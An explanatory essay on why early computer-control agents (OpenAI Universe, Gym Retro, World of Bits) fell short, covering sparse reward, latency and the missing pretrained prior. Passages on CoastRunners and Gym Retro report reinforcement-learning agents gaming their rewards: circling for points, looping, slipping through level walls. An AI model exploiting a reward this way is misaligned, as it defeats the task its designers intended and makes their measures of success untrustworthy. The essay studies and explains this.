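# Why early computer-control agents failed and what their return says about forecasting AI agents

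## What a computer-control agent is and how one is trained

A computer-control agent, now usually called a "computer-use agent", is an AI system that operates software through the interface people use. It receives images of the screen and responds with mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes. Researchers at OpenAI and Stanford University tried to train general agents of this kind in 2016 and 2017, got much less than they hoped for, and moved on to other work. Agents built on language models made the idea work from 2024 onward. Explaining the delay requires a few terms, nearly all of which can be illustrated by booking a flight on an airline's website.

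### The loop

The agent receives an instruction, such as "book the cheapest direct flight from London to Lisbon on 3 March", and a screenshot of a form with boxes for the cities and the date and a Search button. It replies with one action, perhaps a left click 412 pixels from the left edge of the screen and 305 from the top. The click places the cursor in the "From" box, the agent receives a new screenshot, and it types "London". This repeats through the list of flights, the passenger details and the payment page until the agent stops or runs out of steps. Researchers call one complete attempt a rollout.

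*cua-speedrun* (2026), a benchmark for the speed of these agents, defines a task as an interactive environment, its starting state, an instruction in ordinary language and a verification function, or verifier. The verifier checks at the end whether the right ticket exists. During training, its result can also serve as the reward, the number that the learning algorithm is designed to increase. The harness, ordinary software around the model, takes the screenshots and carries out the clicks.

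The list of possible actions is short. The agent in *SCALECUA* (2026) can click in several ways, drag, move the pointer, hold and release the mouse button, scroll, press key combinations, type text and wait. The approach is attractive because these actions cover most office work on a computer. The difficulty is that they refer only to positions and keys, not to flights, forms or on-screen buttons.

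### Pixels, page code and programming interfaces

A program can also book a flight without reading the screen. Some airlines publish an application programming interface (API), a set of commands that other programs can use. A program sends the airports and the date in a fixed format and gets back a list of flights. This is fast and exact, but people have to build and maintain each connection. Gao, Bu and colleagues (2024), in *Generalist Virtual Agents*, see this as the weakness of voice assistants such as Siri and Cortana, which match spoken requests to API commands and need manual repairs when the systems behind them change.

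The Document Object Model (DOM) is a middle option between the API and the screen. It is the structured text description of a web page that a browser builds from the page's code, and in it the Search button is a labelled item in a tree. *The BrowserGym Ecosystem for Web Agent Research* (Le Sellier De Chezelles, Gasse and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways for an agent to press the same "Upvote" button. The agent can click element 169, using an identifier that BrowserGym attaches to the button, or it can click at x = 121, y = 197. Both ways require picking the right item, but clicking by coordinates also requires finding it on the screen. This step from an intention ("press Search") to the right position is called grounding. Current tests use both methods. In *HealthAdminBench* (2026), which covers healthcare administration, some agents read the accessibility tree, a structured description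 of the page's elements, and choose an element by its identifier, while agents with only a screenshot have to infer where to click.

Working without the DOM is harder, but there are practical reasons to do it. Gao and colleagues point out that commercial websites often obscure their code to deter automated copying. The code of a real page can also be too long for a language model to process. The DOM also leaves out much of how a page looks, such as colours, the contents of images and overlapping elements. *OS-MAP* (2025), a benchmark that gives agents only screenshots, reports that structured text sometimes produces better scores, but treats the screenshot as the more general input. The 2016 projects also accepted a harder task in exchange for generality, years before general-purpose models could read a screenshot.

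### How an agent learns

The policy is the learned rule that maps what the agent has observed to its next action. In the systems of the past decade, this rule is a neural network, and training adjusts the network's internal numbers until the rule is good.

Reinforcement learning does this by trial and error: actions that led to reward become more likely. The DeepMind researchers Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, set out the version that mattered most for the early agents. At each step $t$ the agent receives a reward $r_t$, often zero, and it tries to maximise the discounted return

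$$R_t = r_t + \gamma\, r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots + \gamma^{T-t}\, r_T$$

in which the factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less, and $T$ marks the end of the attempt. Suppose the flight task pays 1 for the right ticket and 0 for everything else, a booking takes 30 steps, and $\gamma$ is 0.99. The return from the very first click of a successful booking is then $0.99^{29}$, or about 0.75.

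The algorithm estimates a value $Q^*(s,a)$ for every action $a$ in every situation $s$: the return to expect from taking that action and acting as well as possible afterwards. These values obey the Bellman equation,

$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a') \,\right]$$

where $s'$ is the situation that follows. In words, an action is worth its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. Credit therefore travels backwards. The click on "Pay" acquires value because a ticket follows it, then the click that opened the payment page acquires value, and so on back to the first box of the form. If no rollout ever reaches the ticket, there is no credit to pass back and every value stays where it was.

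This is the problem of sparse reward, in which the agent is rewarded only after a long sequence of actions ends in success. A learner without other guidance has to find its first success by accident. Mnih and colleagues had their agent act at random with a probability that started at 1 and fell to 0.1 over the first million frames. Random actions are much less likely to succeed on a web form than in most games. A screenshot of 1280 by 800 pixels has about a million positions, and a button of 100 by 30 pixels covers 3,000 of them, so a random click hits it about once in 340 tries. If the booking took six such clicks and no typing, random clicking would succeed about once in 1.6 quadrillion attempts.

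The same algorithms can be excellent when reward is dense, meaning frequent and incremental. In *Gym Retro* (2018), OpenAI gave the example of Gradius, a shooting game that awards points for each enemy hit. It also reported that existing algorithms "have a hard time" when reward is sparse or a game requires planning more than a few seconds ahead.

Behavioural cloning is one way to avoid relying on accidental success. Researchers record people booking flights and train the policy to predict, from each screen, what the person did next. But the agent learns only from screens the demonstrators visited. If it picks the wrong month and no demonstrator ever did, the recordings contain no example of how to recover.

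The other way is pretraining, which trains a model on a large general body of data, such as web text, before it practises any particular task. A vision-language model also learns from images and can take a screenshot as input. Pretraining gives the model a prior, which is what it already knows or tends to do before practice. *From Pixels to Actions* (Kumaran and Hassabis, 2015) describes an agent that lacked one. A person who sits down to the game Breakout already knows how a ball bounces off a wall, whereas the agent had only the pixels, the control paddle and the score. Similarly, somebody new to an airline's website knows that the "From" field is for a city and that the return flight comes after the outward one. An agent that starts from scratch has to learn even this by trial and error. If a prior makes one early attempt in fifty succeed, reinforcement learning can build on those successes.

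### Why the idea looked ripe in 2016

The Atari results were the strongest encouragement. The 2013 system received shrunken greyscale images of the game, four frames at a time, and chose among 4 to 18 joystick actions. Mnih and colleagues gave it no game-specific information and used the same network design and settings for all seven games. It beat every earlier learning method on six and an expert human player on three. By February 2015 the DeepMind team had extended the method to 49 games. Kumaran and Hassabis reported that it outperformed earlier machine-learning methods on 43 of them and scored above 75% of a professional player's level on more than half of the 49. They were already considering more practical tasks, such as asking the Google app to plan a backpacking trip through Europe.

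From there, computer control looked like a change of scale, because a desktop computer also has a screen, and its controls are a mouse and keyboard. OpenAI released Universe, a platform that offered games and websites to learning agents through screen and keyboard. MIT Technology Review's article on the release, *New Tool Lets AI Learn to Do Almost Anything on a Computer* (2016), listed online forms, e-mail and spreadsheets among the tasks that agents might learn.

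In 2009, Branavan, Chen and colleagues had already used reinforcement learning to operate Windows. In *Reinforcement Learning for Mapping Instructions to Actions*, they trained a program to follow Microsoft's help articles in Windows 2000. They kept 40 of the 128 articles for the final test, and the program learned from the computer's feedback, without human-written solutions. It chose 64.7% of the individual actions correctly and got every action right in 37.5% of the test articles. A simple rule that left-clicked on the first object whose name appeared in each sentence scored 28.7% and 10% on the same two measures.

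When Branavan and colleagues rewarded the program only for reproducing a hand-annotated sequence of actions, the procedure became mathematically equivalent to ordinary supervised learning, a close relative of behavioural cloning. Trained this way, the program got 52.5% of the articles right. With annotations for just 20 of the 70 training articles and computer feedback for the rest, it got 47.5% right, most of the way from its score with computer feedback alone to its score with full annotation.

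These results are good, but the set-up removed most of what makes computer control hard. Instead of looking at the screen, the program received a list of the visible buttons, menus and boxes from a Windows programming interface and chose its targets from that list, so it didn't have to learn to recognize them from pixels. It had about 27 choices per action, whereas a click on raw screen coordinates has a million. The help articles also spelled out the steps, which a request to book a flight doesn't do. Feedback was frequent too. Branavan and colleagues thought it was too hard to check whether a computer problem had really gone away, so they checked whether at least one word in each sentence of the article matched an object then on the screen. If none did, an earlier step had probably gone wrong, and the program received a penalty. The average article had about ten actions in four or five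 sentences, so the program got feedback every two or three actions. With 27 choices at each of ten steps and a reward only at the end, a random learner would have needed hundreds of trillions of attempts.

The Atari results had two limits. DeepMind used one learning method for many games, but a network trained on one game could not play another well, as the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) notes. Scientific American (2016) quoted the researcher Hernández-Orallo on networks that had learned to navigate a maze: "If you change the colour of the maze, the system is completely lost." The other limit was that in some games, such as Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, reward is so rare that random exploration seldom finds it. Hosu and Rebedea (2016), in *Playing Atari Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Human Checkpoint Replay*, made progress on these two games by starting the agent from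 points that human players had reached. A web form poses both problems, since every airline lays out the page differently and the reward comes at the end. Universe was meant to address the differences between tasks by giving agents many environments to practice in, on the theory that an agent with enough variety would have to learn something general.

### What counts as failure and as return

"Failure" means that the agents of 2016 and 2017 did not learn general computer use and that their makers dropped the projects. The code page of OpenAI's *Universe*, for example, now opens with a notice that deprecates it in favour of Retro, a library for research on games. But organisations drop projects for many reasons, so the learning results are stronger evidence of failure. World of Bits, the 2017 project on web tasks, described its results as adequate and the gap between agents and humans as large,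 in a passage quoted by The Decoder in *OpenAI's new agent moves its 2017 vision for AI closer to reality*. The agents may therefore have succeeded on small tasks even though they did not learn to use computers in general.

Andrej Karpathy, who worked on a web-page agent within the Universe project, has since called the effort "way too early". In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he blamed sparse reward and the lack of a pretrained language model to build on. His explanation is plausible, but he is a participant speaking with hindsight, and other things also changed between 2017 and 2024. The Decoder quotes Casey Chu, who worked on OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, guessing that the computing power used in training had grown something like 100,000-fold.

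"Return" means that agents with the same interface, screen in and mouse and keyboard out, complete realistic tasks, as they have since 2024. OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025) meets this definition. It works from raw pixels with a virtual mouse and keyboard, and it completed 38.1% of the tasks in OSWorld, a benchmark of real desktop applications, where people complete 72.4%. The definition is modest. Nine months later, Karpathy told Patel that agents still could not do computer use, but he had in mind an agent that one could employ like an intern. The definition also leaves the method of training open. The interface and the ambition returned (the ChatGPT agent team's codename for its computer-use work was "World of Bits 2"), but training now started from a pretrained model instead of an untrained network.

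The main cases, by date:

- **2016 to 2018:** Universe, OpenAI's platform of games and websites.
- **2017:** World of Bits, which applied the idea to web tasks and introduced the small artificial tasks of MiniWoB.
- **2018 to 2023:** work on MiniWoB and its extension, MiniWoB++.
- **2024 to 2025:** Anthropic's Claude computer use and OpenAI's Operator.
- **2025 onwards:** reinforcement learning on top of pretrained models, and agents trained on screen recordings.
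- **2026:** OSWorld 2.0, whose tasks take skilled people over an hour on average.

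## OpenAI Universe, 2016 to 2018

OpenAI released Universe on 5 December 2016. The software could turn almost any program into a practice environment for a learning agent, without access to the source code. In June 2016, OpenAI had set a goal of training a single agent to solve a wide variety of games (OpenAI, 2016). Universe offered that variety of games and, in principle, every other task people do on a computer.

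### How Universe connected an agent to a program

OpenAI's example at launch was Dusk Drive, a racing game written for the Flash browser plug-in. To train an agent on it, a researcher starts a Docker container, which packages a program with everything it needs to run. A script in the container opens a Chrome browser, loads the game and clicks through the opening menus. The container also runs a server for Virtual Network Computing (VNC), a standard way of operating one computer from another. Through the VNC connection, the agent receives images of a 1024 by 768 pixel screen and sends back key presses and pointer movements. An agent that keeps sending "press the up arrow" drives the car forward.

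Universe sent the reward over a separate connection, which also carried diagnostics and commands such as which game to load. Obtaining the reward was harder, because each Flash game stores its score in its own way, while an Atari emulator keeps it at a known place in memory. OpenAI therefore trained a neural network to read the score from the screen, after ordinary text-recognition software struggled with the games' unusual fonts, animations and moving backgrounds.

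Most Universe environments had no reward signal. OpenAI counted over 1,000 environments in the release, but only "a few hundred" with a reward signal. Of the 1,000 Flash games, 100 had one. In the other environments, an agent could observe and act, and people could record demonstrations, but there was no reward to use for reinforcement learning.

Universe also ran in real time. In Gym, OpenAI's earlier toolkit, a game normally stands still until the agent has chosen its next action, but a Universe program kept running while the agent chose. Over the public internet, an image took about 110 milliseconds to reach the agent, the agent took 10 to choose an action, and the action took another 30 to have an effect. The total delay fell from 150 milliseconds to 40 when everything ran on one machine.

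People react more slowly than that, in about 250 milliseconds, but the delay causes a particular problem for reinforcement learning. In the Bellman equation, an action takes effect in the situation the agent sees, but with a delay it takes effect in a later one. What happens next also depends on earlier actions that haven't taken effect yet and don't show on the screen, so two identical screenshots can require different actions.

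### What OpenAI expected

OpenAI wanted a single agent that could use its experience in Universe to master unfamiliar and difficult environments quickly, which it called "a major step towards general intelligence". Agents at the time started every task from scratch. OpenAI hoped that practice in Universe would give them prior knowledge, which later agents got from pretraining.

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, described the goal to several journalists. In Quartz's *A new tool lets artificially intelligent algorithms control computers*, he imagined an agent that had learned to read and knew what certain buttons do on the internet, and could then use that knowledge in a program it had never seen, such as Photoshop. He told MIT Technology Review that Universe's most important product would be general-purpose algorithms, which could also be used in robotics and language processing.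 Wired's launch article, which MacSurfer reproduced, quotes him saying that "an AI should be able to solve any problem you throw at it". The article also reports him saying that OpenAI was already building agents that transferred at least some learning from one driving game to another.

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer, told Quartz that a lack of environments was holding back work on general agents. His colleague Jack Clark (2016) went further, writing in the AI research newsletter *Import AI* that the field's new strategic battleground was "environments and computation, rather than static datasets". Clark's claim now looks premature, since the agents that revived computer control in 2024 started from models pretrained on very large static datasets.

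OpenAI modelled Universe on ImageNet, the collection of labelled photographs that had driven progress in image recognition. Its designers had meant it to be nearly impossible, yet error rates fell from 28% in 2010 to 3% in 2016. Brockman wanted a task that current methods could not solve but could start on, with "a smooth gradient" from there to the goal. One weakness of the comparison is that a model can learn from its error on every labelled photograph, whereas nine in ten of Universe's Flash games returned no reward. ImageNet also came with an agreed measure of progress. OpenAI promised a benchmark for transfer learning, the reuse of experience from one task in another, "in upcoming weeks", but the one it presented in April 2018 ran on a different platform.

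OpenAI gave no date for the general agent and wrote in the launch post that solving Universe would take an agent far beyond current techniques. Outside researchers were interested but cautious. Michael Bowling, who had helped create the standard set of Atari environments, liked the concept but told Wired that he couldn't say how well it would work because he hadn't used it. Emma Brunskill of Carnegie Mellon University doubted that Universe would lead to a fully general AI. She objected in MIT Technology Review that trial and error requires a great many errors, which is unacceptable in areas such as education: "I don't want to have a million students not learn fractions."

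### Results on Pong and racing games

OpenAI published *universe-starter-agent* (2016), a small agent for other researchers to build on. It used an algorithm called A3C, in which several copies of the agent, called workers, play at the same time and pool what they learn in one shared network. The agent's documentation gives results for two games.

OpenAI tested an agent on Pong, one of the easiest Atari games. When the agent ran the game directly, 16 workers solved it within 30 minutes and 32 workers within 10. Through a VNC remote desktop, the agent needed up to two hours when it ran in the same cloud as the game, and it had difficulty solving the game at all when the game was in the cloud and the agent ran elsewhere. OpenAI did not state how many workers the VNC runs used, so the times give only a rough idea of how much the remote desktop slowed learning. The comparison between the two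 VNC setups is more informative, because the game and the algorithm were the same and the main change was a longer delay.

In the launch post, OpenAI also compared the Pong agent with people. After an hour of training, the agent scored +17 on a scale from −21 to 21, while people scored −11. But this version of Pong ran at four times normal speed, which handicapped the people far more than the agent.

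The other game was Neon Race, a Flash racing game. With 16 workers, the agent reached 80% of the maximum score in one to two hours and the full score in about 12. The full 12 hours amount to about eight days of play across all the workers, or some 3.5 million frames at the game's five frames per second. OpenAI reported that its training had also worked on several other racing games after standard adjustments, and that it had trained agents on slither.io, an online snake game.

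These results show that reinforcement learning could work through a screen and a keyboard, even with delays and a score read from the picture. They provide very little evidence about the general agent, because each result is for one game that the agent learned by playing it. OpenAI warned users that it had tuned the starter agent for Pong over VNC and could not guarantee its performance on anything else. Neither the launch post nor the starter agent's documentation gives a score for one agent across many environments, or for an agent that learned a new game faster because it had practised others.

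### The boat that went in circles

Sixteen days after the launch, Clark and Dario Amodei described a different kind of problem in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). They had trained an agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in Universe. The goal is to finish the race quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress. OpenAI had assumed that a high score would mean a good race and had included the game in an internal benchmark for racing.

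The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and repeatedly knock over three targets just as they reappeared. Despite catching fire, hitting other boats and going the wrong way, it scored on average 20% more than human players. The learning algorithm had worked properly, but the reward was wrong because maximising it was a different task from the one OpenAI intended.

DeepMind (2020) later used the boat as a standard example of this problem. It described the points as a shaping reward, an extra payment on the way to a goal, and noted that such payments can change the best strategy unless they are "potential-based". A potential-based reward for moving from situation $s$ to situation $s'$ has the form

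$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\Phi$ is a fixed score for each situation, such as the distance covered along the course. Over $T$ steps the discounted rewards cancel in pairs and leave only $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$. If the boat comes back to where it started, this is zero or less (as long as $\Phi$ is never negative), so circling earns nothing. The targets in CoastRunners paid out afresh on every lap.

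Clark and Amodei proposed three remedies. An agent could imitate people, nearly all of whom would try to finish the race. People could rate the agent's attempts, and very little feedback might have been enough. Or an agent with experience of many games could infer that the goal of a race is to finish. They pointed out that this kind of inference could go wrong too, for instance if an agent learned from racing games that leaving the road matters little.

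The problem is worse for computer control because most software has no score at all. Wired noted at the launch that researchers would have to invent a reward for signing in to a website or looking up a fact on Wikipedia, and that nobody yet knew which rewards would help.

### OpenAI's explanation, and what Gym Retro showed

In April 2018 OpenAI replaced Universe with Gym Retro, a platform of classic console games. *Retro Contest* (2018), which announced the change, explains in one sentence why Universe had not given good results. Its environments ran asynchronously, meaning they did not wait for the agent, and could run only in real time. They were also often unreliable because the software had to detect the state of the game from the screen.

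All three are handicaps. Asynchronous running produces the delays that made the Pong agent fail at a distance. A game that runs only at its natural speed limits how much practice an agent gets per hour, whereas a simulator can often run much faster. Screen reading can corrupt the reward. If the network reads a score of 1,100 as 7,100, the algorithm credits the latest actions with 6,000 extra points.

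Gym Retro dealt with each of these problems. Its emulator advances one step each time the agent acts, and OpenAI read the score and other facts from listed locations in the console's memory. OpenAI also gave up most of its original ambition, because an agent in Gym Retro presses the buttons of a games console and never operates a browser, a spreadsheet or a mouse. But with the engineering problems gone, OpenAI could test the idea behind Universe, that practice on some tasks helps with new ones.

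In *Gotta Learn Fast*, Nichol, Pfau and colleagues (2018) ran this test on three Sonic the Hedgehog games. They split 58 levels into 47 for training and 11 for testing. The test levels had mostly familiar objects and scenery in new layouts. An algorithm could practise on the training levels for any length of time, and then had a million timesteps, about 18 hours of play, on each test level. Its score was its average over those 18 hours, so slow learning lowered the score. The maximum score was between 9,000 and 10,000.

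The main algorithms were PPO, which adjusts the policy directly in small steps, and Rainbow, an improved version of the method that DeepMind had used on Atari. A simple script called JERK served as a comparison. It ignores the screen, tries runs and jumps more or less at random, and repeats whatever scored best.

| Player | Practice on the training levels | Average score on the test levels |
|---|---|---|
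| PPO | none | 1,489 |
| JERK | none | 1,904 |
| Rainbow | none | 2,749 |
| Rainbow | yes | 2,969 |
| PPO | yes | 3,128 |
| People | two hours | 7,438 |

OpenAI stressed in its announcement that earlier practice had nearly doubled PPO's performance. On these 11 levels practice slightly more than doubled it, so something useful did carry over. But PPO without practice was a weak baseline, since it scored lower than a script that used no information from the screen. PPO with practice scored 14% higher than the best algorithm that learned from scratch, and Nichol and colleagues wrote that their best transfer results were not much better than that algorithm's. After two hours on the training levels and one hour on each test level, people scored more than twice as much as any algorithm.

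The benefit also varied widely between levels. On one level of Green Hill Zone, practice raised PPO's score from 2,478 to 8,769, above the human average of 8,166. On a level of Star Light Zone, it lowered the score from 2,134 to 1,445. After about 50 million timesteps of joint training, PPO kept improving on the training levels but did no better on the test levels, which suggests it was learning those particular levels rather than how to play Sonic.

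OpenAI then opened the problem to everyone. In its *Retro Contest* (2018), whose results were published in June, 923 teams registered and 229 submitted a solution. The winning team scored 4,692 out of a possible 10,000 on a new set of levels. It had extended OpenAI's own method, PPO with practice on the training levels, which scored 4,070. The second-place team scored 4,446 with Rainbow trained from scratch, and found that practice on the training levels made its results worse. OpenAI was surprised that some of the top entries were only tuned versions of its own baseline algorithms.

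Rewards continued to cause trouble. The basic Sonic reward grows with the distance the character has moved to the right, so running in circles earns nothing. But some levels require the player to go left for a while, and one of these stretches takes an average player 20 to 30 seconds to get past. Nichol and colleagues removed the penalty for going back, but the agent still had no signal from the reward for when to do so. One PPO agent learned to slip through the walls of a level to get further right. When OpenAI extended Gym Retro to over 1,000 games in May 2018, it reported many games in which agents collected points in endless loops, like the boat.

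### What the explanation leaves out

OpenAI's three reasons explain why Universe was frustrating for research, but not why there was no general agent. Gym Retro removed all three problems, and transfer still stayed weak even between levels of closely related games. The Sonic test was far easier than the one Sutskever had described, because the controls and rules differed only slightly between games and the goal was always to reach the end of the level.

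Running many environments in parallel could also have eased the real-time limit. Nichol and colleagues trained PPO on the Sonic levels with 188 parallel workers for hundreds of millions of timesteps. Each hundred million timesteps is about 77 days of play at normal speed, which 188 copies of the game could complete at that speed in about ten hours. OpenAI had said at the launch that it could connect one agent to hundreds of Universe environments at once. Running that many remote desktops would have been possible, though expensive and awkward.

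The Sonic results do not prove, however, that Universe's central idea of training on a wide variety of environments was wrong. Forty-seven levels of one series is a small sample, and *Gotta Learn Fast* leaves open whether an agent trained on thousands of different environments would have done better. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019), which introduced a later set of OpenAI game environments, also stresses the small number of Sonic levels, reporting that agents had struggled to generalise from them and that progress had been hard to measure.

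In July 2017, before Universe closed, Sutskever listed several ideas that AI still lacked in a message in the *OpenAI Email Archives*, a collection of the founders' correspondence. One was how to use a system's understanding of one thing to help it learn another, which is what Universe was meant to achieve. He also suggested that slow computers might explain all of AI's past failures. He was writing about the whole field and did not mention Universe, but missing ideas and insufficient computing power are both deeper explanations than a slow remote desktop.

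OpenAI's explanation is least convincing for the browser tasks released with Universe, which came closest to ordinary computer use. A web form has no animated score to misread, and it does not change while the agent decides, so a delay of 150 milliseconds hardly matters. On the day of the launch, OpenAI had reported a different obstacle on some browser tasks, where reinforcement learning ran into "difficult exploration problems" and agents succeeded only when they copied human demonstrations.

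## World of Bits, 2017

OpenAI called the browser tasks in Universe "World of Bits". The description of Universe on PyPI, the public index of Python software, lists them with the Atari and Flash games. Agents operated all of them through the same remote desktop. At the launch, Sutskever told MIT Technology Review that the browser tasks could inspire an AI able to do many everyday chores. Eight months later, Shi, Karpathy and colleagues (2017) reported in *World of Bits* how far such an agent had got.

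The five researchers, from Stanford and OpenAI, thought games lacked realism. Websites are realistic in the same way as the photographs and texts used in research on images and language, because people made them for their own purposes. But websites are hard to use for reinforcement learning because they change all the time, which makes experiments hard to repeat, and they don't come with a reward.

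### Three sets of tasks

MiniWoB, the simplest set, avoids both drawbacks by using small artificial web pages. It has 100 tasks, each on a page 160 pixels wide and 210 high, the size of an Atari screen. One task shows an e-mail inbox with an instruction such as "Find the email by Ilka and forward it to Krista." The Farama Foundation now hosts the tasks' documentation, and its *Environments List* also includes clicking a named button, dragging numbers into order, picking a date, winning at tic-tac-toe and deleting a file in a terminal. Researchers outside the project could use 80 of the tasks. Most of the others were meant for a hidden test set, which OpenAI kept off its website.

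A short program in each page acts as the verifier. According to the Farama Foundation's *Reward* page, the agent receives a reward between −1 and 1 only at the end of an attempt. Some tasks give partial credit, and a positive reward shrinks as time passes. In the foundation's *Basic Usage* guide, the example instruction is "Click button ONE", and a correct click after two seconds earns about 0.8, which implies a ten-second limit.

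The next set of tasks used the real booking forms of four airlines. To make the tasks repeatable, Shi and colleagues recorded the traffic between the browser and each website and replayed it offline. The agent saw the airline's real page, but nothing it did reached the airline. However, a replayed site could respond only to requests that somebody had made during the recording. Each instruction listed the flight details, such as the departure city and date. If the agent filled in all the required fields and submitted the form, its reward was the fraction of fields that were correct.

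The third set was meant to provide variety on a large scale. Shi and colleagues paid crowdworkers to write questions that people could answer using a website, and to record themselves finding the answers with keyboard and mouse. This produced 11,650 questions with answers. The recorded answers solve the reward problem, because a program can compare the agent's answer with the recorded one. New tasks also take less work to add, since nobody has to write a verifier for each website. Universe had relied on programmers to connect each game and find its score.

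### How the agent learned

The agent was a small convolutional network, a type of neural network that detects the same visual patterns anywhere in an image. It chose a pointer position and a mouse or keyboard action about 12 times a second, based on the screen and the instruction.

Training began with behavioural cloning. People recorded about ten minutes of demonstrations for each MiniWoB task, or about 17 hours in total. Liu, Guu and colleagues (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning on Web Interfaces Using Workflow-Guided Exploration*, put this at about 200 demonstrations per task on average. If $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the policy gives to action $a$ when it sees screen $s$, cloning adjusts the network to make

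$$\sum_t \log \pi(a_t^{\text{human}} \mid s_t)$$

as large as possible, where $a_t^{\text{human}}$ is what the person did at step $t$. Every recorded step therefore teaches the network something.

Reinforcement learning followed. In its standard form for policies like this one, the network changes in the direction

$$\sum_t (G_t - b)\, \nabla \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)$$

where $a_t$ is now the agent's own action, $G_t$ is the return that followed it and $b$ is the return the agent expected. The symbol $\nabla$ stands for the change in the network that would make the action more likely. An attempt that goes better than expected makes its actions more likely. But if every attempt fails and scores −1, the agent comes to expect −1, the difference is zero and the network stops learning.

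### Results on the small tasks

Shi and colleagues measured success relative to people, so 100% would mean that the agent succeeded as often as they did.

| Agent | Success relative to people |
|---|---|
| Random actions | 20.8% |
| Behavioural cloning | 24.8% |
| Cloning, then reinforcement learning | 34.8% |
| The same, on tasks that need the keyboard | 7.8% |
| The same, on compound tasks | 4.3% |

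The fully trained agent scored 34.8%, compared with 20.8% for random actions. The full training procedure closed less than a fifth of the gap between random actions and human performance, and cloning alone closed about a twentieth. The agent did worst on the tasks most like office work, which were compound tasks that combine several kinds of interaction, such as forwarding an e-mail. Its success rate on these was less than a twentieth of people's. The paper's abstract accurately says that agents could complete "a range of" the tasks, but most of those were short mouse tasks.

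The results for individual tasks are more informative. Humphreys, Raposo and colleagues (2022) collected them in *A Data-Driven Approach for Learning to Control Computers* to compare them with a later DeepMind agent. They had to estimate some of the 2017 scores from a chart, so small differences mean little. The human scores come from their own participants.

| Task | 2017 agent | People |
|---|---|---|
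| Keep the pointer inside a moving circle | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| Click the only button on the page | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Click a named button in a form | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Click a named link in a text | 0.31 | 0.99 |
| Click a named colour | 0.23 | 0.97 |
| Act on an e-mail in an inbox | 0.03 | 0.96 |
| Log in with a given name and password | 0.00 | 0.96 |
| Find a given result in a search engine | 0.00 | 0.97 |
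| Search for a flight | 0.00 | 0.87 |

The agent was at least as good as people at following a moving circle, a task that is close to an Atari game and requires no reading. It was also perfect when there was only one thing to click. Its score fell when it had to use a word in the instruction to choose between several things on the screen. Clicking a named colour takes a single action, and even random clicks will sometimes hit the right one, so the agent must have received some reward to learn from. It still scored 0.23, so sparse reward is not a good explanation for this failure. The agent had to learn what the colour words meant from a few hundred demonstrations and its own practice.

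### Results on flight booking

Shi and colleagues reported that, on the airline forms, the agent achieved 20 to 30% of human performance for queries it had trained on and 16% for new ones. The drop suggests the agent had partly memorised its training queries. The new queries were for the same four websites, so the test doesn't show how the agent would have done on an unfamiliar airline's form.

Liu and colleagues report a higher figure for one of the four sites, the Alaska Airlines form, where the 2017 agent's best average reward was 0.57 with about 80 demonstrations. This figure is not directly comparable with the percentages, because it is an average reward for a single site and they are relative to human performance. Neither result is close to that of a usable booking agent. The Alaska task was to search for a return flight with two airports and two dates, so a reward of 0.57 is equivalent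 to getting slightly more than two of those four details right. An agent that entered the right airports and the wrong dates would earn half the reward, even though the result would be useless to the traveller.

### The help that the agent needed

These scores also depended on several workarounds, the most important of which was for typing. To enter "Lisbon" on an ordinary keyboard, an agent has to press six keys in the right order, and a single wrong letter can spoil the field. Shi and colleagues gave the agent a pointer into the query that typed the query's words for it, so it had to select the right words and the right box but not the individual letters. DeepMind's 2022 agent had similar help, which Humphreys and colleagues said avoided the need to learn to write text from sparse rewards alone.

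The agent also had help with reading. Software took the page's text from the DOM, compared it with the words of the query, and marked the places where they were similar, so the agent did not work from the screen alone. The software measured similarity by edit distance, the number of letters one must insert, delete or replace to turn one word into another. "Depart" and "Departure" are three letters apart, so the method can connect them.

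But edit distance measures spelling, not meaning. Suppose the query contains the airport code SFO and the page offers "San Francisco" and "SEA", the code for Seattle. Ignoring capitals, SFO is ten insertions away from "San Francisco", counting the space, and two replacements away from SEA, so the method favours the wrong city. The same problem arises when an instruction uses the word "from" and the form uses "origin".

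Shi and colleagues also removed keyboard shortcuts that close a tab or leave the page, because an agent that presses keys more or less at random will eventually hit one. A person avoids these shortcuts without thinking, but the agent would have had to learn about each one by ruining an attempt. Removing them was sensible engineering, but it made the controls slightly less general than a person's keyboard and mouse, and general controls had been the main attraction of the approach.

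### The arithmetic of sparse reward

Forwarding Ilka's e-mail takes four actions: open the message, press Forward, enter "Krista" and press Send. This is a realistic length for MiniWoB. Liu and colleagues also count a maximum of four steps for the inbox task, and *From Pixels to UI Actions* (2023) reports an average of about three steps in human demonstrations of 59 tasks from the later version of the benchmark. If the policy gives the right action a probability $p$ at each step, the probability of getting $n$ right actions in a row is

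$$P = p^{\,n}$$

Suppose the agent chooses at random from 1,200 possible actions, based on a coarse grid of pointer positions on the screen. If only one action is right at each of four steps, the probability of success is $P = (1/1200)^4$, or about one in $2 \times 10^{12}$. This is too pessimistic, because a button is usually larger than one grid cell. If each target covers ten cells, the probability $p$ of choosing correctly at each step rises to 1/120, and the agent succeeds once in about $2 \times 10^{8}$ tries.

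The training budget was one million steps, or about 23 hours of practice at 12 steps a second. That is less than a third of the 3.5 million frames that OpenAI's starter agent had needed for the racing game Neon Race. Even if every step started a new try, the chance of any success during training would be about 1 in 200.

Among other simplifications, the calculation requires the four right actions to come one directly after another, which greatly affects the result. A ten-second attempt has room for about 120 actions, and some mistakes, such as clicking on an empty part of the page, are harmless. If all mistakes were harmless and the right actions only had to come in the right order, a random agent with ten-cell targets would succeed in about one attempt in 54. A million steps contain about 8,300 such attempts, so the agent would succeed about 150 times, enough to start learning.

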